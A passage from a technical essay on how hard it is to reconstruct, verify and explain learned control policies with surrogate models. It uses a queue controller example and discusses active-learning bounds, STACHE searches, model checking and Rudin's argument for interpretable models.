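Pokou concludes that how hard a policy is to reconstruct depends on the geometry of the boundary, not the size of the state space. This is largely right when the state space grows because the grid is finer. If the queue's length were measured in tenths of a job, there would be 301 possible lengths instead of 31, but bisection between the ends would need only nine queries instead of five.

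The paper's theorem is meant to establish the claim more generally. Let $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ be the smallest number of observations that brings the boundary error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem says that there is some function $\Psi$ for which

$$N(\varepsilon,\delta) \le \Psi(C_B, \varepsilon, \delta).$$

The paper does not specify $\Psi$, so the theorem does not give a number of queries. The boundary complexity $C_B$ is 1 for any boundary between two actions, however intricate, but some of these boundaries can need far more queries than others.

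A policy with two actions, admit and reject, is called monotone if raising any of its $d$ state variables can change the action only from admit to reject. Dividing each variable's range into $m$ equal intervals, numbered from 0 to $m-1$, splits the state space into cells, and each cell's total is the sum of its interval numbers. In the case considered here, the policy admits in every cell with a total below some middle value and rejects in every cell with a total above it.

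In cells whose total equals the middle value, the policy can take either action. Moving from one of these cells to another always raises one variable and lowers another, so the action in one cell does not restrict the action in the other. The analyst has to query each of these cells separately.

With ten intervals per variable, there are 10 such cells for two variables, 75 for three, and about 432 million for ten. Their number grows as $m^{d-1}$. Each cell is $\varepsilon = 1/m$ wide, so locating the boundary to that accuracy can take about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ queries, even though the policy is monotone and $C_B$ is 1.

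A flat boundary is far easier to find. It depends on $d$ numbers, so at accuracy $\varepsilon$ there are about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ candidate boundaries. Each answer rules out at most half of them, so the analyst needs on the order of $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For ten variables and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 33 queries.

Algorithms can get close to this number. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) reports that $O(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ queries are enough for a flat boundary through the centre of a well-behaved distribution. If the boundary can be off-centre and the smaller region contains a fraction $p$ of the states, the lower bound also includes a $\min\{1/p, 1/\varepsilon\}$ term. This term comes from the queries needed to find the smaller region, unless that region is too small to matter.

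Pokou's theorem makes further assumptions that might seem to exclude the difficult monotone policies. One is that, for every pair of actions, the states where the first is at least as good as the second form a convex set. With two actions, both regions must then be convex, so the boundary between them must be flat, because a curved boundary would leave a dent in one region. The theorem would then cover only policies that linear scores can already reproduce. The smooth curves in the experiment generally fall outside it.

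Two other assumptions conflict. Under increasing differences, the difference in value between a higher and a lower action cannot shrink as the state increases, and under submodularity it cannot grow. If both hold, the difference is the same in any two states that can be ordered. In the queue, every state can be compared with the empty queue in the quietest regime, so the difference would be constant everywhere. One action would then always be best (or the two would always tie), and there would be no boundary to find. Pokou probably intended only one of the two assumptions to apply at a time.

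Even if we drop submodularity and consider only flat boundaries, the number of queries still grows with $d$ while $C_B$ stays at 1, so no single $\Psi$ can cover every number of variables. The experiments don't settle how the number of queries grows with $d$, because all the reconstruction tests used two variables. The paper reports that its "decision-compression ratio" grows as $e^{0.69d}$, which is just $2^d$, the rate at which it assumes the complexity of the value function grows. The ratio describes the size of a representation, not the number of queries.

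### What active learning can achieve

The paper leaves lower bounds on the number of queries to future work, but active-learning theory already has them for closely related problems. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2007), Castro and Nowak consider two classes separated by a boundary on which one variable is a function of the others. They measure the boundary's smoothness by a number $\alpha$. Roughly, $\alpha = 1$ means its slope is limited, and $\alpha = 2$ means its curvature is limited too.

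For a deterministic policy, their best error rates after $n$ queries, leaving out logarithmic factors, are

$$n^{-\alpha/(d-1)} \text{ with adaptive queries} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-\alpha/(d-1+\alpha)} \text{ with random samples.}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the random rate is $n^{-1/d}$, the same as for a nearest-neighbour surrogate with $k = 1$. Adaptive querying improves it to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, as if the state had one variable fewer. The table shows how many times more queries it takes to halve the error:

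| Boundary | Sampling | 2 variables | 10 variables | 24 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited slope | Random | 4 | 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Limited slope | Adaptive | 2 | 512 | 8.4 million |
| Limited curvature | Random | 2.8 | 45 | 5,800 |
| Limited curvature | Adaptive | 1.4 | 23 | 2,900 |

Adaptive querying reduces the number of queries by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon$, or about 100 for an error of 1%, whatever the number of variables. With two variables, this can reduce 10,000 queries to 100. With ten variables and a boundary of limited slope, it reduces about $10^{20}$ queries to $10^{18}$, which is still far too many to be practical. These are worst cases, and a boundary that is nearly flat or depends on only a few variables can require far fewer queries.

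Stochastic policies reduce the advantage further, because one misleading answer makes plain bisection discard the half that contains the boundary. The analyst can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this takes many more repetitions near the boundary. If the controller admits with probability 0.6, about 65 repetitions identify the more likely action with 95% confidence. If the probability is 0.51, it takes about 6,800.

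Castro and Nowak show how many more queries this requires with one variable. When the probability crosses one half at a steady slope, halving the excess error takes at least about twice as many queries, whereas for a deterministic policy it takes only one more query. The flatter the probability is around one half, the closer the rates for adaptive and random sampling become. They also warn that practical adaptive methods are often misled by their first few labels and can then do worse than random sampling.

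### Storing the boundary states

Adaptive queries can also supply the records for a nearest-neighbour surrogate. For the queue, the analyst could store the last admission and the first rejection in each regime, such as 17 and 18 jobs in regime 10. With $k = 1$ and the original units, a surrogate using these 42 records reproduces all 651 decisions.

The 42 records make poor precedents, however, because they are all borderline cases. For an empty queue in regime 0, the closest stored state has 14 jobs waiting in regime 13. The surrogate correctly predicts that the controller admits the job, but the precedent bears little resemblance to the state it is supposed to explain. Typical states from the policy's own episodes would make better precedents, but an analyst who adds them needs to check that they have not introduced errors near the boundary.

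### When the analyst cannot choose the states

An analyst who has only recorded episodes can't use bisection. Suppose the log for regime 10 contains admissions with up to 14 jobs waiting and rejections with 21 or more, but nothing in between. The limit could be anywhere from 14 to 20, and the analyst can't query the policy with 17 jobs waiting to narrow the range. Choosing carefully among the recorded states doesn't help, because the log already contains the action for each of them.

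A log sometimes contains many states near the boundary. For example, if a controller lets the queue fill up to its limit, its log will contain plenty of admissions and rejections near that limit. But the policy's behaviour determines which parts of the boundary the log covers, and the analyst can't add states from the parts it misses.

Another problem with bisection is that the midpoint of two realistic states may be impossible. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) distinguishes queries chosen from a pool of existing examples, queries about examples that arrive one at a time, and queries that the learner constructs. Bisection uses constructed queries, which don't have to resemble anything that occurs naturally.

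This hardly matters for the queue, since every whole number of jobs up to 30 makes sense. For a driving policy, the midpoint between an image with an obstacle on the left and one with an obstacle on the right shows two half-transparent obstacles. The network still returns an action and bisection still converges, but the boundary it finds may run through images that no camera would produce. The midpoint of two robot poses may put a foot through the floor.

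With a simulator, the analyst can bisect on a physical setting, such as the obstacle's position for the driving policy, instead of on the state itself. The simulator then produces a realistic image for each query. The analyst can also search recorded episodes for consecutive steps at which the action changes. Both states in such a pair really occurred, but more than one decision boundary may lie between them.

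Even realistic states may be irrelevant. If the arrival regime never rises above 12 in practice, 8 of the 21 bisections in the queue locate limits that the controller never uses. The analyst can avoid the wasted bisections by checking a log to see which regimes occur and bisecting only in those.

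## What can a user conclude about the policy from its surrogate?

A surrogate that agrees with its policy on a large fresh sample of states can still mislead a user who wants more from it than predictions. People use surrogates for at least four purposes, and each needs different evidence:

| Purpose | What the user needs | Is agreement on sampled states enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | A low disagreement rate on the states that will come up | Yes, if the sample resembles those states |
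| Find odd decisions | Records or queries from the places where they occur | It helps, but finding none doesn't rule them out |
| Prove that the policy never does something | The policy's action in every state the claim covers | No |
| Learn why the policy acts as it does | Evidence of which inputs change the action, and sometimes of how the network computes it | No |

### The full queue

Suppose the first queue controller, which admits a job while $10q + 7\lambda$ is at most 240, has a fault in its network that makes it also admit jobs when the queue is full, at 30 jobs. The queue rarely gets that long, because the controller starts rejecting at 25 jobs or fewer. Occasionally, though, a neighbouring server fails and passes on its waiting jobs, which fills the queue. One decision in 1,000 is made when the queue is full, and each time the controller admits a job that the queue has no room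 for.

An analyst builds a surrogate from a log that contains no full queues. The longest queues in the log all led to rejections, so the surrogate also rejects when the queue is full. If it matches the controller everywhere else, its agreement on the controller's own states is

$$0.999 \times 100\% + 0.001 \times 0\% = 99.9\%.$$

The fault barely affects the average because the average weights each state by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm a mistake there would do. At 10,000 decisions a day, the controller causes about ten overflows a day, and the surrogate predicts none of them.

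This surrogate still predicts the next action very well. It can also help the analyst find the fault, but only if the test is large enough and the analyst looks at the individual disagreements. A test on 500 independent states has a 61% chance of including no full queue. A test on 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a list of the disagreements would then show that they all come from full queues.

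Even a crude surrogate, such as a simple linear rule, can be useful because the analyst can examine the few states where the policy departs from it. Each departure could come from a fault in the policy or just a limitation of the rule.

### When a proof about the surrogate fails for the policy

Suppose the operator wants a guarantee that the controller never admits a job to a full queue. The analyst checks the surrogate in all 21 states with 30 jobs waiting and finds that it rejects the job in each. This proves that the surrogate follows the rule, but the network admits the job in all 21 states.

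The proof would carry over to the network if the surrogate and the network agreed in every state that the rule covers. To check this, the analyst would have to query the network in the same 21 states, and those queries would show whether the network obeys the rule without a surrogate.

Bewley's objection to proofs based on decision trees, described earlier, concerned trees fitted to the states that the tree itself visits. The queue example shows that a proof can also fail when the surrogate is fitted to the right states. That surrogate was built from the controller's own log and matched 99.9% of the controller's decisions.

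A policy does not reliably share its surrogate's failures either. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of *Pong*. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw, though the researchers could not rule out others. They added one rule to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The proof is valuable if the tree plays the game, as they intended, but it does not cover the network, which might still lose.

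### How much agreement would a proof need?

Some safety claims allow a small probability of failure, and for these, fidelity does give a bound. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, state it as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement rate and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. If the surrogate reaches a bad state with probability $\hat{p}$, the policy's probability $p$ satisfies

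$$p \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon.$$

If the surrogate disagrees with the policy on a share $\varepsilon$ of the policy's own states, at most a share $H\varepsilon$ of $H$-step episodes contain a disagreement, and in the others the surrogate and the policy behave identically.

Farooq and Iqbal applied this to five simulated drones that had to capture three targets without colliding. Their decision trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions. A model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model, put the chance of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But for episodes of 200 steps, the bound $H\varepsilon$ is 4.2, which gives no information because no probability can exceed 1.

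For the bound to guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the trees would have to match at least 99.9965% of actions. Even this threshold is too low, because the disagreement rate is for one drone and any of the five can deviate.

The researchers therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The drones collided in 0.2% of episodes and captured all three targets in 48.2%, compared with the 43.8% predicted by the model of the trees. The predicted and actual collision rates were close partly because few of the disagreements happened where a collision was likely. Only 7% occurred next to another drone, while 68% occurred in crowded areas.

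The simulation provides good evidence that the networks rarely collide under the simulated conditions. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 independent episodes has a 95% interval of about 0.13% to 0.31%, which is well below the limit. This result does not depend on any proof about the trees.

### Checking the policy itself

Researchers use surrogates for proofs because neural networks are hard to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in *Pong* could change before the controller's action changed. The calculation took less than three seconds per state for a decision tree, while a specialised tool for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

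Some claims about a policy are easier to check directly than others. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes formal from probabilistic guarantees, and single-step from multi-step guarantees. The claim "never admit a job to a full queue" concerns single steps, so the analyst only needs to query the policy. The claim "overflow in fewer than 1% of episodes" also depends on how jobs arrive and leave, so the analyst needs a model of the system or many test runs.

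*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes a tool called COOL-MC, which can give an exact answer when there are finitely many states and their transition probabilities are known. It queries the policy in the initial state, adds every state that the chosen action can lead to to a map, and repeats this for each new state. A model checker then calculates the probability of the event from the map. For the queue, this takes at most 651 queries.

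For larger systems, the analyst can run the policy many times and calculate a statistical bound on its performance. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 10,000 runs per test configuration to obtain a lower bound that holds with high confidence. Neither method requires a surrogate.

### STACHE: an exact search around one decision

STACHE, Elashkin and Grumberg's search method, also queries the policy directly, but it explains a single decision instead of checking a rule. It returns the connected region of states where the policy takes the same action, called the robustness region, and the closest states where the policy takes a different action, called minimal counterfactuals.

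STACHE measures distance by adding up the differences in the numerical variables and counting 1 for each category that doesn't match. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then works as follows:

1. Put the current state on a list of states to check.
2. Take the next state from the list and query the policy.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add this state to the region and put its unseen neighbours on the list.
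4. If the action is different, record this state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty, then keep the closest counterfactuals.

Suppose the faulty queue controller rejects a job when 18 others are waiting in regime 10. The search finds a region of 261 rejecting states, bordered by 42 admitting states. Of those 42, 21 are the last admissions before the normal limit in each regime, and the other 21 are the full-queue states. The search therefore finds the fault that the surrogate missed, using 303 queries.

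The only minimal counterfactual is the state with 17 jobs in regime 10, at distance 1. The controller would also have admitted the job in regime 8, but that state is at distance 2, so STACHE leaves it out. As with a nearest-neighbour surrogate, the answer depends on counting one job as the same distance as one step of the arrival regime. The search is exact only for the variables and distance measure that the user chose.

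Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They compared a network at three stages of training:

| Situation | Untrained | Half trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's location | Drives north into a wall, 9 states | Picks up, 3 states | Picks up, 3 states |
| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | Not reported | Drives north (wrong), 1 state | Drives south (correct), 125 states |

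The three pickup states differ only in the destination, so the trained network's pickup action correctly does not depend on where the passenger is going. Moving the taxi one row or the passenger to another location changes the action.

A user cannot tell from the size of a region alone whether a decision is good. A small region indicated precision for the pickup but confusion for the half-trained driver, and a user must know the correct action to distinguish the two. The paper also reports these figures for only two states, so its conclusion that regions shrink for precise actions and grow for navigation is tentative.

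In MiniGrid, a small navigation game, one forward move had a region of 16 states and another had a region of only two. The researchers call the second move brittle. But in a grid world, an agent one cell off course may be right to turn, so a small region is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

The full search has to query every state in the region and along its border. If a policy had ten variables with 21 values each and a region covered 1% of the states, the search would need more than 160 billion queries.

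A shorter version of the search stops at the distance of the closest counterfactual. For the rejected job, it takes five queries but stops long before reaching the full queue. The number of queries grows quickly with that distance. With ten numerical variables, it can reach 21 at a distance of 1, about 36,000 at a distance of 5, and 8.1 million at a distance of 10. The search must first round continuous variables to a grid, so it can miss changes between grid points.

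### Equally faithful surrogates can give different reasons

STACHE shows which changes alter a decision, but a surrogate fitted to a log may not. With 15 jobs waiting, the normal queue controller admits the next job in regimes up to 12 and rejects it in regimes of 13 and above. Suppose the network also takes the time of day as an input, and the regime is always 13 or above during office hours and 12 or below at other times. A surrogate fitted to that log could not separate the effect of the regime from that of the time of day.

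Two surrogates could match every recorded decision with 15 jobs waiting, yet one could attribute the rejections to heavy arrivals and the other to the time of day. An analyst can't decide between them from the log alone, but one with query access can test what the controller does in regime 16 at midnight.

A nearest-neighbour surrogate can lead a user to infer the wrong reason for a decision, even though it states no reason itself. If its distance measure includes the time of day, the precedents for a rejection at noon will mostly come from around noon. The user may infer that the time influenced the decision, but the precedents have similar times because the analyst chose to include time in the distance measure.

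*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A model that uses race could then still predict the scores fairly well. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

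Copies of a policy can behave identically and still differ in which inputs affect them most. Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same decisions of an optimal taxi controller. When the task was to complete five jobs, 82 of the networks behaved identically in every state they could reach. The researchers then ranked the ten state variables by how strongly small changes in each affected a network's output. A variable marking the end of the task ranked first, followed by fuel in some networks and one of the taxi's coordinates in others.

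The differences in ranking may be less significant than they look, since two variables with almost equal scores can easily swap places. But the networks also behaved differently when the task became longer. The researchers tested five of them, and these are the probabilities that each completed all its jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
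| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The optimal controller completed every job in all four tasks. Perfect fidelity on five jobs therefore did not guarantee fidelity on six. The experiment doesn't show that the differences in sensitivity caused the failures, because the researchers did not test whether particular rankings were associated with particular failures.

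If two policies take the same action in every possible state, no number of black-box queries can tell them apart, even if they compute their actions differently. Queries can reveal which inputs change the action, but an analyst has to look inside the network to learn how it uses those inputs.

### Policies with memory

So far, the policy's action has depended only on the current state. Some networks also carry information from one step to the next. Suppose the queue controller becomes stricter for a while after each overflow. With 15 jobs waiting in regime 5, it might usually admit the next job but reject it if there was a recent overflow.

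A surrogate that uses only the queue length and arrival regime must predict the same action whenever those two match. If the controller admits in 70% of these cases, even the best surrogate is wrong in the other 30%, however many records it stores. The records look like those of a stochastic policy, even if the controller is deterministic and has memory. An analyst with query access can tell which it is by replaying the same history several times. A deterministic policy with memory will always take the same action at the end, while a stochastic policy may not.

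The remedy is to add relevant history to the state, such as the number of steps since the last overflow. The analyst must guess what information the network keeps from earlier steps, and each added variable makes close precedents harder to find. STACHE and COOL-MC need the same change because both assume that the current state determines the action.

The networks in Farooq and Iqbal's drone experiment had memory. Trees that used only each drone's 14 raw observations matched 78.2% of actions, and a larger set of 50 features raised this to 97.9%. But features based on history accounted for less than 5% of the trees' branches, and most of the improvement came from features such as the distance to the nearest target. Low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses memory, since the surrogate may lack useful information about the present.

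### Should the policy be readable from the start?

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that a surrogate makes faults harder to trace, because a strange result could come from either model. They recommend making decisions with a readable model wherever possible.

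They also dispute that readable models are generally less accurate. In Rudin's main example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

This evidence comes mostly from classification, and the case is weaker for control. In the distillation benchmarks described earlier, simple policies performed worse on average than the originals on robot tasks and Atari games. Rudin and colleagues themselves list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges. Even a type of model that is usually readable, such as a tree, can be too large to read. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network.

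The main argument for surrogates is that the person who needs an explanation often can't replace the policy. A regulator or a customer, for example, may have to assess a sealed controller that is already running. Bewley recommends treating a surrogate in this situation as a scientific instrument, using it to reveal the policy's flaws and reporting its uncertainties openly. If the analyst can query the policy, a single query shows whether a strange action in the surrogate is also the policy's action, though not whether the action is a mistake.

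This argument does not help a company still choosing a controller. Rudin proposes that sellers of black boxes for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how well readable alternatives perform. For the queue, such a comparison might well favour the readable controller, since Pokou's linear rule came very close to the optimal policy.
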